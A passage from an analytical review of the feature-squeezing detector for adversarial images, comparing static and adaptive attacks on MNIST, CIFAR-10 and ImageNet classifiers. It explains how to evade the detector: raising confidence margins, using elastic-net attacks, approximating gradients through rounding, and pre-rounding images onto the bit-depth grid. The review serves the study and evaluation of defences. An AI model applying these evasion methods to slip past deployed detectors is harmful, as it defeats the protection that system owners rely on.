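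The weak results on colour images are for FGSM and BIM, two old attacks that need little computation. On CIFAR-10, FGSM, the oldest attack in the software library, fooled the classifier on 85% of the images, and the detector missed 79% of those. FGSM therefore got past both the classifier and the detector on about 67% of the images, although it takes 0.02 seconds per image and was not designed to evade any detector. The same calculation gives about 41% for BIM. On ImageNet, the figures are 56% for FGSM and 36% for BIM. By contrast, the detector caught every successful CIFAR-10 example from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which took over 10 seconds per image.

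### Why the simple attacks got through

Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM got through because they make larger changes than the newer attacks, whereas their squeezers are suited to small ones. Their own measurements of distortion on CIFAR-10 allow a check:

| Attack | L-infinity distortion | L2 distortion | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 55.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity, next class | 0.012 | 0.446 | 98.1% |
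| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity, least likely class | 0.014 | 0.527 | 100% |
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 20.8% |

The explanation fits FGSM but not BIM. BIM made smaller changes than either version of the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack, by both measures, yet the detector caught it far less often. On ImageNet, too, BIM changed images less than the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack aimed at the least likely class, but the detector caught 64% of the BIM images and all of the Carlini-Wagner ones. The choice of target also counts against the explanation. In every pair of attacks, reaching the least likely class took a larger L2 change than reaching the next class, yet the detector caught the least likely version at least as often.

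On colour images, the detector caught the three untargeted attacks least often. Its unweighted average detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 51% for untargeted attacks and 96% for targeted ones. On ImageNet, the averages were 62% and 98%. An untargeted attack can push an image into whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, so the result may be more stable than an image steered to a distant class. Targeting can't fully explain the difference, though, because the detector did well against the untargeted FGSM and BIM attacks on MNIST, where 1-bit rounding removes most of their changes.

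Another difference is that the Carlini-Wagner attacks stop pushing an image into the wrong class at the chosen confidence margin, whereas BIM keeps raising the classifier's error until it runs out of steps. BIM may therefore push the image further into the wrong class for a change of the same size, and squeezing would then be less likely to restore the correct class. This is a reasonable guess, but the average probabilities of the wrong class (95% for BIM, about 98% for the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack) neither confirm nor refute it. Testing it would require the logits, which Xu and colleagues did not report.

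The median filter restored the right label on 83% of DeepFool's CIFAR-10 images, but a detector using that filter alone caught only 72% of the successful ones. DeepFool's wrong labels had an average probability of 73%, so on some images squeezing probably corrected the label without changing the predicted probabilities enough to reach the detection threshold.

### MagNet and the price of fewer false alarms

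Xu and colleagues also compared their detector with MagNet, which uses trained filters. For a fair comparison, they raised their own thresholds until both detectors had the same false positive rate.

| Dataset | False positive rate | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

MagNet performed clearly better on MNIST, and feature squeezing performed better on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues argued that their method still takes less computation because it needs no training. The comparison covers only MagNet's detectors, not the step that corrects images they miss.

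I find the drop in feature squeezing's own figures more informative than the contest.

 

Lowering the false positive rate on MNIST from 3.98% to 0.40% reduced the detection rate by 19 percentage points, and lowering it on CIFAR-10 from 4.93% to 1.28% reduced the detection rate by 23 points. The headline detection rates of 98% and 85% therefore hold only if the defender can tolerate false alarms on about one legitimate image in 20.

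Few defenders can tolerate these false positive rates if attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, as in the earlier example, only 1.7% of alarms are real on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on MNIST and 1.0% on ImageNet. The stricter thresholds from the MagNet comparison raise this share to 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on MNIST, but miss more attacks. For half of the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 85%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.085%, or one legitimate image in 1,200. The CIFAR-10 test half held only about 550 legitimate images, too few to measure a rate that low.

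This arithmetic treats each input separately, which understates the detector's value to a system that can count alarms across many inputs. An online service that receives 20 images from one client would get about one alarm on average if the client is honest and about 17 if every image is a successful adversarial example of the kinds tested. The detector also flagged 20% of failed attacks on MNIST, 22% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on ImageNet, well above the rates for legitimate images, although fewer than 30 attacks failed on each of the colour datasets. A system that has to act on a single image, such as a car reading a road sign, cannot combine alarms in this way.

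### Sample sizes and the choice of attacks

Each attack's detection rate is based on about 50 images or fewer, because there were 100 seed images per dataset and half of the examples were set aside. The CIFAR-10 rates correspond to 10 of 48 images for FGSM (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 34%) and 22 of 40 for BIM (40% to 69%). Both attacks clearly evaded detection much more often than the Carlini-Wagner attacks, but the exact rates are very imprecise. Even a perfect score on 50 images is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The attacks also share the same 100 seeds, so 1,100 adversarial images provide less information than 1,100 independent ones. For ImageNet, 100 photographs can cover at most a tenth of the classes.

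Choosing the squeezers using the same attacks also tends to inflate the results, but probably not by much on CIFAR-10, where the median filter alone did almost as well as the best combination.

The mix of attacks matters far more. Six of the eleven were Carlini-Wagner attacks, which the detector caught almost every time on colour images, and only three were untargeted. The overall rate of 85% is an average over this mix. If Xu and colleagues had used only the untargeted attacks, they would have reported about 51% on CIFAR-10 with the same detector and images. A real attacker does not choose attacks at random, so the lowest rate in the table is a better guide to security than the average.

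### Later comparisons by other researchers

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, ran the most thorough independent test. They compared eight detectors on four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Their version of feature squeezing was close to the original, with the same kinds of squeezers and a target of 5% false positives. All their attacks were static and untargeted. Some had full access to the classifier, some transferred from a stand-in classifier, and some used only the classifier's outputs. The average detection rates for feature squeezing were:

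| Dataset | Full access | Transferred | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6% | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.9% | 44.5% | 47.9% |
| SVHN | 35.1% | 33.4% | 75.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 28.6% | 24.9% | 27.8% |

These results agree with the original paper on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the detection rate of 43.9% is about half the original 84.53%, although Aldahdooh and colleagues called the results consistent. Most of the gap disappears when only untargeted attacks are compared, because the original detector averaged 51% against those. Several other differences between the tests could explain the rest. Aldahdooh and colleagues used a less accurate CIFAR-10 classifier (89% against 95%), but this can't be the main factor, because their SVHN classifier was 95% accurate and detection there was even worse. They also allowed BIM larger changes, up to 8/255 per pixel, about four times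 the size in the original test. The detector caught 8.7% of those examples, little more than its false positive rate of 5.1%, and an even smaller share at higher attack strengths.

Xu and colleagues detected at least 98% of Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, but Aldahdooh and colleagues detected only 56%. Aldahdooh and colleagues set the confidence margin to zero, while Xu and colleagues had deliberately raised the confidence of their attacks. As with DeepFool, the lower margin may well have made the attack harder to detect. The different classifier and the lack of a target could also have contributed.

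Aldahdooh and colleagues used thousands of legitimate images to set each threshold and got false positive rates between 5.1% and 5.3% on all four datasets. This supports the view that the 8.33% on ImageNet in the original experiment came from having too few images rather than from a flaw in the method. They did not rerun the detectors on ImageNet, but quoted detection rates of 43% for FGSM and 64% for BIM from another group's paper. These match the original figures so closely that they may not be a separate measurement.

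Their rankings of the detectors need to be interpreted with some care, because the false positive rates differed. On MNIST, feature squeezing detected 94.6% of attacks and MagNet 78.7%, the reverse of the earlier ranking, but feature squeezing had a false positive rate of 5.27%, compared with 0.2% for MagNet. On SVHN, MagNet detected slightly more attacks than feature squeezing, with a tenth of the false positives. A detector called NIC, which checks activity in every layer of the network, detected 78.7% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 10% false positive rate.

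*Provable Adversarial Detection* also uses feature squeezing as a baseline, reduced to a single median filter and with a 20% false positive rate. The attacks on it were static, since the adaptive ones targeted only the paper's own detector. On CIFAR-10, it classified inputs as clean or adversarial with an accuracy of 86.0% for a Carlini-Wagner attack, 74.4% for PGD and 60.9% for FGSM. If the test sets were half clean and half adversarial, these accuracies correspond to detection rates of about 92%, 69% and 42%. As Xu and colleagues also found, FGSM was the hardest to catch, followed by the iterative attack and then Carlini-Wagner. Against attacks that blur the image, rotate its colours or alter its frequencies, accuracy was between 50% and 53%, close to chance.

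The same paper tested three attacks from 2023 and 2024 and reported F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. With a standard ResNet-18 classifier, feature squeezing scored between 0.46 and 0.62. Flagging every input would score 0.67 on an evenly balanced test set. Feature squeezing's scores probably understate the full joint detector's performance, because the test left out some of its squeezers and researchers proposing a rival method have little reason to tune their baselines. But the original CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that the missing squeezers would improve the scores only a little.

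*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* lists as a limitation that detectors of this family apply only to image classifiers. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) nevertheless adapts the idea to models that answer questions about images. Its attack aims to preserve the image's meaning and appears to have been made without knowledge of feature squeezing. The adapted score detected this attack about as well as an older one, whereas a detector based on distances in the model's feature space detected the new attack less well. However, the adapted score measures how much the transformations change the model's marks when its answers are graded against the correct ones. A deployed detector would not have the correct answers, so the result provides little evidence of how well feature squeezing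 would protect such a model in use.

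## Tests with the same attacks at higher strength

Xu and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack at a single confidence margin, κ = 10, and their detector detected every successful example on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used the same attack but raised the margin. They attacked 100 randomly chosen test images from each dataset, using the published joint detectors with the original classifiers and thresholds. They did not test the ImageNet detector.

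Sharma and Chen's attacks were still static, because each one computed its changes from the classifier alone. They ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, a related attack called EAD, and I-FGSM, which Xu and colleagues called BIM. For the first two, they raised κ from 10. For I-FGSM, they raised ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel, from the original values of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10.

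### The elastic-net attack

EAD stands for "elastic-net attack to deep neural networks". Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The function f and the margin κ are the same as before, and setting β to 0 gives the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. A faint change to a pixel adds almost nothing to the squared L2 term, so the Carlini-Wagner attack spreads faint changes over many pixels. The L1 term adds β per unit of change, however small the change is, so with this term the attack makes faint changes only to pixels that matter to the classifier.

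After each gradient step, EAD handles the L1 term by resetting any pixel within β of its original value to that value, and moving every other pixel β closer to its original value. With β = 0.01, pixel changes of 0.006, 0.05 and −0.3 become 0, 0.04 and −0.29.

This concentrates the change on fewer pixels. When Chen and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST, the average L1 distortion fell from 22.6 to 13.6, but L2 rose from 1.95 to 2.40 and L-infinity from 0.51 to 0.85. EAD's examples also transferred better. Those made on an ordinary MNIST network fooled a defensively distilled one up to 99% of the time, compared with 88% for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

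### Why a wider margin survives squeezing

If the wrong class's logit is far enough above the others, squeezing can shrink that gap a lot while lowering the class's probability only slightly, so the detection score stays low.

In an invented example with only two classes, the right class leads by 10 in the logits on the legitimate image, and the attack makes the wrong class lead by κ. Squeezing undoes half of that change, so the right class's lead becomes (10 − κ)/2.

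| κ | Wrong class's lead after squeezing | Score | MNIST detector (threshold 0.0029) | CIFAR-10 detector (threshold 1.1402) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | flags | passes |
| 20 | 5 | 0.013 | flags | passes |
| 30 | 10 | 0.0001 | passes | passes |

A higher κ requires a larger change to the image, which gives the squeezer more to remove, but the wrong class's lead after squeezing still grows. The detector's threshold determines how large that lead must be. With two classes and a confident wrong prediction, an example passes the MNIST detector only if the wrong class still leads by about 6.5 after squeezing. On CIFAR-10, the wrong class can fall slightly behind and the example still passes. Xu and colleagues wrote in a May 2017 note that squeezing works so well on the Carlini-Wagner attacks partly because those attacks change the image as little as possible.

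### How many examples got through

The table gives the untargeted attack success rates against the joint detectors. Sharma and Chen used different values of κ on the two datasets.

| κ | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 24% | 32% | 46% |
| 20 | 15% | 80% | – | – |
| 30 | 64% | 95% | 78% | 78% |
| 40 | 87% | 97% | – | – |
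| 50 | – | – | 96% | 94% |
| 70 | – | – | 100% | 100% |

Untargeted I-FGSM reached 100% success on both datasets once ε was high enough. Targeted I-FGSM also reached 100% on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it reached only 78% when aimed at the "next" class and 67% when aimed at the least likely one. The targeted Carlini-Wagner and EAD attacks reached at least 97% on each dataset at the highest κ, though on CIFAR-10 they succeeded less often than the untargeted versions at κ = 10 and κ = 30. For example, the Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at the "next" class on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% at κ = 10 to 51% at κ = 30 and 98% at κ = 50.

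The 32% in the first row involves no increase in strength. Xu and colleagues had run the Carlini-Wagner attacks only with a target in the experiment behind the published detection rates. At the same κ of 10, Sharma and Chen got no images past the CIFAR-10 detector with either target, but about a third got through when any wrong label counted as success. The average L2 change was 0.274, slightly less than the 0.288 that Xu and colleagues measured for their attack targeting the "next" class. The higher success rate without a target fits the earlier pattern in which the detector did worst on untargeted attacks.

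On MNIST, EAD beat the Carlini-Wagner attack in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks tied at κ = 30 except against the least likely class, and at κ = 50 the Carlini-Wagner attack was ahead in all three modes (96% to 94%, 98% to 96% and 94% to 90%). With 100 images, gaps that small could easily be chance, so EAD seems to have helped on CIFAR-10 only at the lower margins. Sharma and Chen wrote that EAD outperformed the Carlini-Wagner attack in all cases, but the CIFAR-10 results don't support that.

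The 1-bit squeezer, which removes all but large changes to black and white pixels, may explain why EAD helped so much more on MNIST. At κ = 10, the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.88 for EAD and 0.57 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, so more of EAD's changes probably survived rounding. Sharma and Chen did not test this explanation.

### How much the images changed

How much these success rates matter depends on how large the changes were. Sharma and Chen described them as "minimal visual distortion". They based this on sample pictures, without setting a limit in advance or asking people to judge the images. Their measurements for some of the strongest untargeted attacks allow a rough check:

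| Dataset and attack | Success | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 87% | 42.0 | 3.59 | 0.831 |
| MNIST, EAD, κ = 30 | 95% | 20.2 | 3.26 | 0.957 |
| MNIST, I-FGSM | 100% | 196.0 | 10.17 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 96% | 59.3 | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, EAD, κ = 50 | 94% | 42.4 | 1.55 | 0.206 |
| CIFAR-10, I-FGSM | 100% | 81.2 | 1.83 | 0.070 |

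These averages probably include some examples that fooled the classifier but not the detector, because Sharma and Chen also reported distortions for settings at which no examples got past the detector.

The claim is plausible on CIFAR-10. I-FGSM changed no colour value by more than 0.070, or about 18 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and the average change was about 7 steps. The maximum change was almost nine times the limit Xu and colleagues set for the same attack, but a person would very likely still recognise the object. The claim is less plausible for the targeted version, which needed a limit (ε) of about 0.3. Sharma and Chen acknowledged that distortion was generally more apparent in targeted examples.

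The claim of "minimal" distortion is harder to accept on MNIST. I-FGSM needed an ε of 0.9, and Sharma and Chen conceded that the distortion was clear. Its L1 distortion of 196 is an average change of 0.25 per pixel. EAD's total change was far smaller, equal to switching about 20 pixels between black and white. But an average MNIST digit contains only about 100 pixels' worth of white ink, so EAD's change amounts to roughly a fifth of the digit. People could probably still read most of these digits, though they would notice the blemishes.

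### What limit is fair

The Madry Lab, a research group that had adversarially trained an MNIST classifier, ran a competition to attack it in which no pixel could change by more than 0.3. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) objected that this limit excluded attacks designed for other norms and was a poor measure of how visible a change is. Xu and colleagues also treated 0.3 as a reasonable limit when they clipped the changes made by an adaptive attack.

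An attack that minimises L1 or L2 distortion has no reason to keep the largest single change small. Compare two ways of altering a digit of 784 pixels:

- changing 20 pixels by 0.9 gives an L1 distortion of 18, an L2 distortion of 4.0 and an L-infinity distortion of 0.9;
- changing every pixel by 0.3 gives 235, 8.4 and 0.3.

Only the second alteration satisfies the competition's rule, although its total change is 13 times larger. In the 2017 paper, Sharma and Chen found visible noise in images from PGD, an iterative attack like I-FGSM, even at 0.3. When EAD and PGD images had the same L-infinity distortion of about 0.8, the EAD images looked much cleaner. This comparison supports their point about the norm, but it makes EAD seem a better attack than it was, because at those settings EAD fooled the Madry Lab's classifier 40% of the time and PGD fooled it 99.9% of the time.

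Limiting L-infinity distortion to 0.3 would rule out the typical example in every MNIST result that Sharma and Chen tabulated against feature squeezing, where the lowest average was 0.57. It would also rule out the typical example from six of the ten MNIST attacks in the original experiment by Xu and colleagues, which had averages between 0.66 and 1.00. Catching those attacks counted towards the detector's 98% detection rate, so a defender can't reasonably dismiss successful attacks of similar size.

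The limit also suits this detector, because it excludes nearly everything that could survive 1-bit rounding. A limit on L1 distortion alone would be just as unfair to attacks such as I-FGSM. It would be better to limit each attack in the norm it minimises and report success at several sizes of change. Evaluators would also have to state whether the change must be invisible or the image need only remain recognisable. If nobody sees the images before they are classified, recognisability seems the more relevant standard.

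At κ = 20 on MNIST, untargeted EAD got past the detector 80% of the time with an average L2 distortion of 2.77. Xu and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which targeted the "next" class, had a slightly higher average of 2.87, yet the detector caught all of its successful examples. The attacker therefore evaded the detector by using a different attack with no fixed target, without needing a larger L2 distortion.

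### The same approach on other detectors

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested EAD against MagNet, the defence with trained filters. Again the attacker took no account of the defence. With 1,000 images per dataset, up to 90% of untargeted EAD examples got past MagNet on MNIST and up to 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

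Raising κ alone did not work on MNIST, because MagNet's detectors catch more of the very strong examples. EAD succeeded most often at a moderate κ of 15, where the filter was starting to fail and the detectors were not yet effective. When Lu and colleagues added two more detectors to the MNIST version, EAD's best success rate fell to 56%.

Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet and could not reproduce the strong results in the original MagNet paper, so they may have attacked a weaker version. Some of their MNIST distortion figures are also mathematically impossible as printed, because they give L1 distortions smaller than the L2 distortions of the same examples. There is little doubt about MagNet's weakness, though, since Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, beat it at least 99% of the time with an attack designed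 for it.

A third detector measures local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how an input's distances to its nearest neighbours grow inside the network. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) gave it an unusual advantage by training it on the same attack, at the same κ, used to test it. Its detection rate for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 still fell from 89% at κ = 0 to 65% at κ = 10 and 43% at κ = 20. When trained on five values of κ together, it detected only 42% to 45% of attacks at every value, including κ = 0.

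### One setting or many

Feature squeezing's detection rate falls steeply as attacks get stronger. On CIFAR-10, it detected every targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 example at κ = 10 but missed almost all of them by κ = 50. Xu and colleagues had not chosen an especially weak setting, since they had tuned their attacks to produce confident errors, but a static test at one value of κ could not show them how quickly detection would fall as κ rose.

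Raising κ requires no knowledge of the detector, so these results count as failures of the minimum test, at least for anyone who accepts changes of this size. Sharma and Chen recommended testing defences at the greatest strength at which images still look like the originals. The MagNet results suggest that testers should try the whole range up to that limit, because the strongest setting is not always the most effective.

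## Attacks designed against the feature-squeezing detector

An attacker who knows about the joint detector has to meet two conditions with one image. The classifier must give the altered image x′ a wrong label, and the score must stay at or below the threshold T for every squeezer s:

‖g(x′) − g(s(x′))‖₁ ≤ T

The detector acts on the largest score, so a single squeezer that restores the right label is usually enough to expose the attack. Xu and colleagues called evading the detector a much harder problem than finding an ordinary adversarial example. In a conference talk, they formulated the attack as minimising the sum of three terms. The first falls as the wrong label becomes more likely relative to the right one, the second measures the size of the change to the image, and the third is the detector's score.

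The second condition is stricter when the threshold is lower. On MNIST, the threshold is 0.0029, so every squeezed copy must get the same wrong label as the original, unless the original's wrong class had a barely higher probability than another class. The CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402 is far looser, and an image can pass even if squeezing restores the right label.

### Getting a gradient through the squeezers

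A gradient attack uses the rate at which the score changes as a pixel changes, and rounding hides this. At 1 bit, pixels of 0.30 and 0.31 both round to 0. The slope of the rounding function is zero everywhere except at the cutoff of 0.5, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined. An attacker who computes the gradient through the rounded copy gets only zeros.

The median filter doesn't have this problem, because its output is always the value of one pixel in the window and the gradient passes straight to that pixel. The software that He and colleagues were using had no median filter, so they wrote one and used its gradient directly in their attack.

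To defeat rounding, He et al. used random restarts. The optimiser attacks the classifier as if there were no rounding. After each step, the attack rounds the current image and checks whether the classifier gets the rounded copy wrong. It repeats the search from several randomly disturbed versions of the original image and keeps the successful result with the smallest change. He et al. acknowledged that this method relies on the optimiser finding suitable images by chance and might fail.

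The second method searches only among images that are already rounded. It keeps a probability for every allowed colour level at each pixel and draws an image from these probabilities. Because the probabilities are continuous, the method can adjust them using gradients, which Gumbel-softmax passes back from the drawn image. Each step raises the probability of levels that push the classifier towards a wrong label.

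The usual answer today is more direct. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and called it backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the real squeezer when it computes the prediction, but pretends when it computes the gradient that the squeezer did nothing:

∇ₓ f(s(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at s(x)

The approximation is reasonable because a squeezer is meant to return an output close to its input. Suppose an image has a single pixel, which the squeezer rounds to a value z of 0 or 1, and the wrong class leads by 10z − 6. The pixel starts at 0.45 and rounds to 0, so the wrong class trails by 6. The true gradient is zero, but the approximate gradient is 10, so the attacker brightens the pixel. Two steps of 0.03 take it to 0.51, which rounds to 1, and the wrong class then leads by 4. Any one step may be misleading,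 so the attack tends to need more steps than usual, but the errors largely average out. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation for the prediction as well as the gradient worked much less well, or not at all.

Other stand-ins approximate the squeezer more closely. Chen and colleagues replaced rounding with a weighted average of the allowed levels, giving nearer levels more weight. At 1 bit with their MNIST setting, a pixel of 0.45 becomes 0.27 and a pixel of 0.55 becomes 0.73. The slope is steep near the cutoff and almost zero near black or white, so the attack concentrates on the grey pixels it can push across the cutoff. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) trains a separate model to imitate a transformation and takes the gradient from that model.

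If the defender draws the squeezer's settings at random for each image, a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues therefore average the gradient over many draws, a method known as expectation over transformation. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. Against a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network, averaging over ten draws per step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without changing any pixel by more than 0.031.

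Xu and colleagues had criticised MagNet as an easy target because an attacker can compute gradients through all of it, which implied that feature squeezing had an advantage. That advantage disappeared in February 2018, the month they presented the final version of their paper, when Athalye and colleagues published a method for approximating gradients. Athalye's group tested the approximation on ImageNet against bit-depth reduction and other image transformations. For bit-depth reduction, they treated the rounding step as if it did nothing, and reported that the attack bypassed the defence.

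### Images that rounding leaves unchanged

A simpler reason to doubt that rounding to 5 bits adds much security is that an attacker can round the image first. If every colour value already lies on one of the 32 allowed levels, the squeezer returns the same image, the classifier returns the same probabilities, and the score for that squeezer is zero whatever the label. Rounding any image this way changes each colour value by at most 1/62, or about 0.016.

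The attacker also has many such images to choose from. Each colour value lies between two levels, both within 0.032 of it, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are about 2³⁰⁷² fully rounded images within that distance. This number does not prove that the classifier gets one of them wrong, but a search over rounded images by He and colleagues provides better evidence. At 3 bits on CIFAR-10, a much coarser grid, the search found a misclassified rounded image for every original. The average L2 change was 2.32, and rounding the original images alone changes them by 2.27, so changing the label added very little.

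At 5 bits, rounding a CIFAR-10 image to the grid changes it much less, by an average L2 distance of about 0.52 if colour values are spread evenly between levels. The same calculation gives 2.29 at 3 bits, close to the 2.27 that He and colleagues measured. The 5-bit change is more than twice that needed to fool an undefended classifier, but about the same size as the changes made by one of the static attacks in the original tests.

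Saving the image to an ordinary file makes the score close to zero rather than exactly zero. The file stores 256 levels per colour, and the 5-bit levels don't fall exactly on them, so saving moves each value by up to 0.002 and the squeezer moves it back. The change in score makes no practical difference at a threshold of 1.1402.

On MNIST, the grid consists of pure black and pure white, and moving an image onto it requires large changes. Rounding an original digit to 1 bit changes it by 2.57 on average in the L2 norm, and the search over rounded images needed a change of 7.49 to alter the label. An attacker who may change a pixel by only 0.3 can't turn a grey pixel of 0.4 black or white.

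The argument applies only to bit-depth reduction. An image on the grid still has to get past the median filter and non-local means. But in the static tests the median filter accounted for most of the detection on colour images, and its gradient is the easiest of the three squeezers' to obtain.

### The first attack on the detector

Warren He and colleagues published their attack in 2017, working from early versions of the method and with full knowledge of the detector. They drew 100 random test images from each dataset, dropped those the classifier got wrong, and ran an untargeted attack of the Carlini-Wagner L2 type on the rest. They attacked each squeezer alone, counting a success if the classifier mislabelled the squeezed image, and then attacked the combined detector.

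| Dataset | Defence | Success | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 100% | 1.38 |
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding | 100% | 3.86 |
| MNIST | 2-bit rounding | 99% | 1.69 |
| MNIST | 2×2 median | 100% | 1.57 |
| MNIST | 3×3 median | 100% | 1.29 |
| MNIST | 1-bit and 2×2 median, combined detector | 100% | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | – | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3-bit rounding | 100% | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median | 100% | 0.205 |
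| CIFAR-10 | 3-bit and 2×2 median, combined detector | 100% | 0.601 |

The median filter gave negligible protection. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier took no more change to the image with the filter than without it. On MNIST, a 5 by 5 filter made the attack easier, with an average change of only 0.612, presumably because the filter had already erased much of the digit. Rounding MNIST images to 3 bits or more made no difference either. Only rounding to 1 or 2 bits on MNIST and to 3 bits on CIFAR-10 forced the attacker to make larger changes.

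For the combined detector, the attack ran one copy of the classifier on the image and another on its smoothed version, and weighted their gradients equally. It left the rounded version of the image out of the gradient but included it when computing the detector's score, and it kept only images that scored below 0.3076. On MNIST, the average L2 change was 4.76, which is 3.4 times what an undefended classifier requires and equivalent to switching about 23 pixels between black and white instead of two. The increase is substantial, but the change is still within the range of the static attacks that Xu and colleagues used on MNIST, which averaged between 2.9 and 5.9.

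On CIFAR-10, the average change of 0.601, if spread evenly over the picture, would shift each colour value by about 3 on the 0-255 scale. The successful attacks had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for legitimate images, so by the detector's measure they looked slightly more normal on average than real photographs. A few photographs that squeezing damages badly probably raise the legitimate average a lot, so a stricter threshold might still catch some attacks, but it would also cause many false alarms.

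Evading the combined detector on CIFAR-10 took less distortion than evading rounding alone (0.601 against 0.945). He and colleagues concluded that a combined detector is not always stronger than its strongest part. The result is odd, because adding a condition shouldn't make the attacker's task easier. However, the two tests differed slightly, since a borderline image can satisfy the combined test while its rounded copy barely keeps the right label. The search against rounding alone was also probably inefficient, because it had no gradient to guide it towards images that survive rounding, whereas in the combined attack the smoothed copy pushed images further into the wrong class. All the distortions in the table are therefore upper limits, and a better search might well find smaller ones.

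In the same paper, He and colleagues also defeated a combination of three unrelated detectors.

### The reply on MNIST

The MNIST attacks had an average score of 0.209, which is below the early threshold of 0.3076 but about 70 times the final one of 0.0029, so the final detector would have caught most of those images. Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code from He and colleagues and ran it against their final MNIST detector, using the same 100 digits as in their static tests. They set the score the attack aimed for to 0.0029, kept its other settings and added two targeted versions. They then made the detector less predictable by drawing the cutoff for 1-bit rounding from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625.

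| Test | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff, no limit on the change | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed cutoff, changes clipped to 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random cutoff, no limit | 17% | 16% | 8% |
| Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs at once, no limit | 47% | 35% | 29% |

Xu and colleagues attributed the drop from 100% to 68% to their better classifier and much lower threshold. They also reported that the attack took about 20 seconds per digit, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. The extra time is weak evidence of security. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack.

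The defence's partial success in the first row is mostly due to a weak attack. With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace a 7 with a genuine picture of a 6. The classifier would label it a 6, and the detector would pass it about 96% of the time. Athalye and colleagues' general test is that an attack needs improving if it does not reach 100% success with unlimited distortion. Sharma and Chen bypassed the same MNIST detector without using knowledge of it, by raising the confidence margin of an elastic-net attack.

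One likely cause is that the attack kept settings chosen for a threshold a hundred times higher. An image scores below 0.0029 only if the model's wrong prediction is so confident that it hardly changes under either squeezer, and a search that favours small changes to the image tends to stop well before reaching that confidence. The prediction on the rounded copy also had to match the prediction on the unrounded image to within a fraction of a percentage point by chance, because rounding gave the attack no gradient to follow.

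Xu and colleagues base their case for the detector on the second row. They wrote that the success rates in the first row are not a useful measure of robustness, because the attack could change any pixel by any amount. The successful changes were large, with the biggest change to a single pixel averaging between 0.79 and 0.89, and many of the resulting images looked obviously suspicious.

### What clipping a finished attack measures

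For the second row, Xu and colleagues took the finished adversarial images and reduced every pixel change larger than 0.3 to 0.3. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero. They presented this as a more realistic measure, since many papers treat 0.3 as the largest reasonable change on MNIST.

But the 1% success rate comes from clipping finished attacks, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could do within the limit. Suppose that the attack raised a black pixel to 0.8. The pixel rounds to white, so the change also appears in the 1-bit copy and helps to fool the classifier there. After clipping, the pixel is 0.3 and rounds back to black. The 1-bit copy now looks like the original digit, and the two predictions probably disagree. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the cutoff within the limit, so an attacker who knew about the limit would use as many of those as possible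 and adjust the rest of the image to suit.

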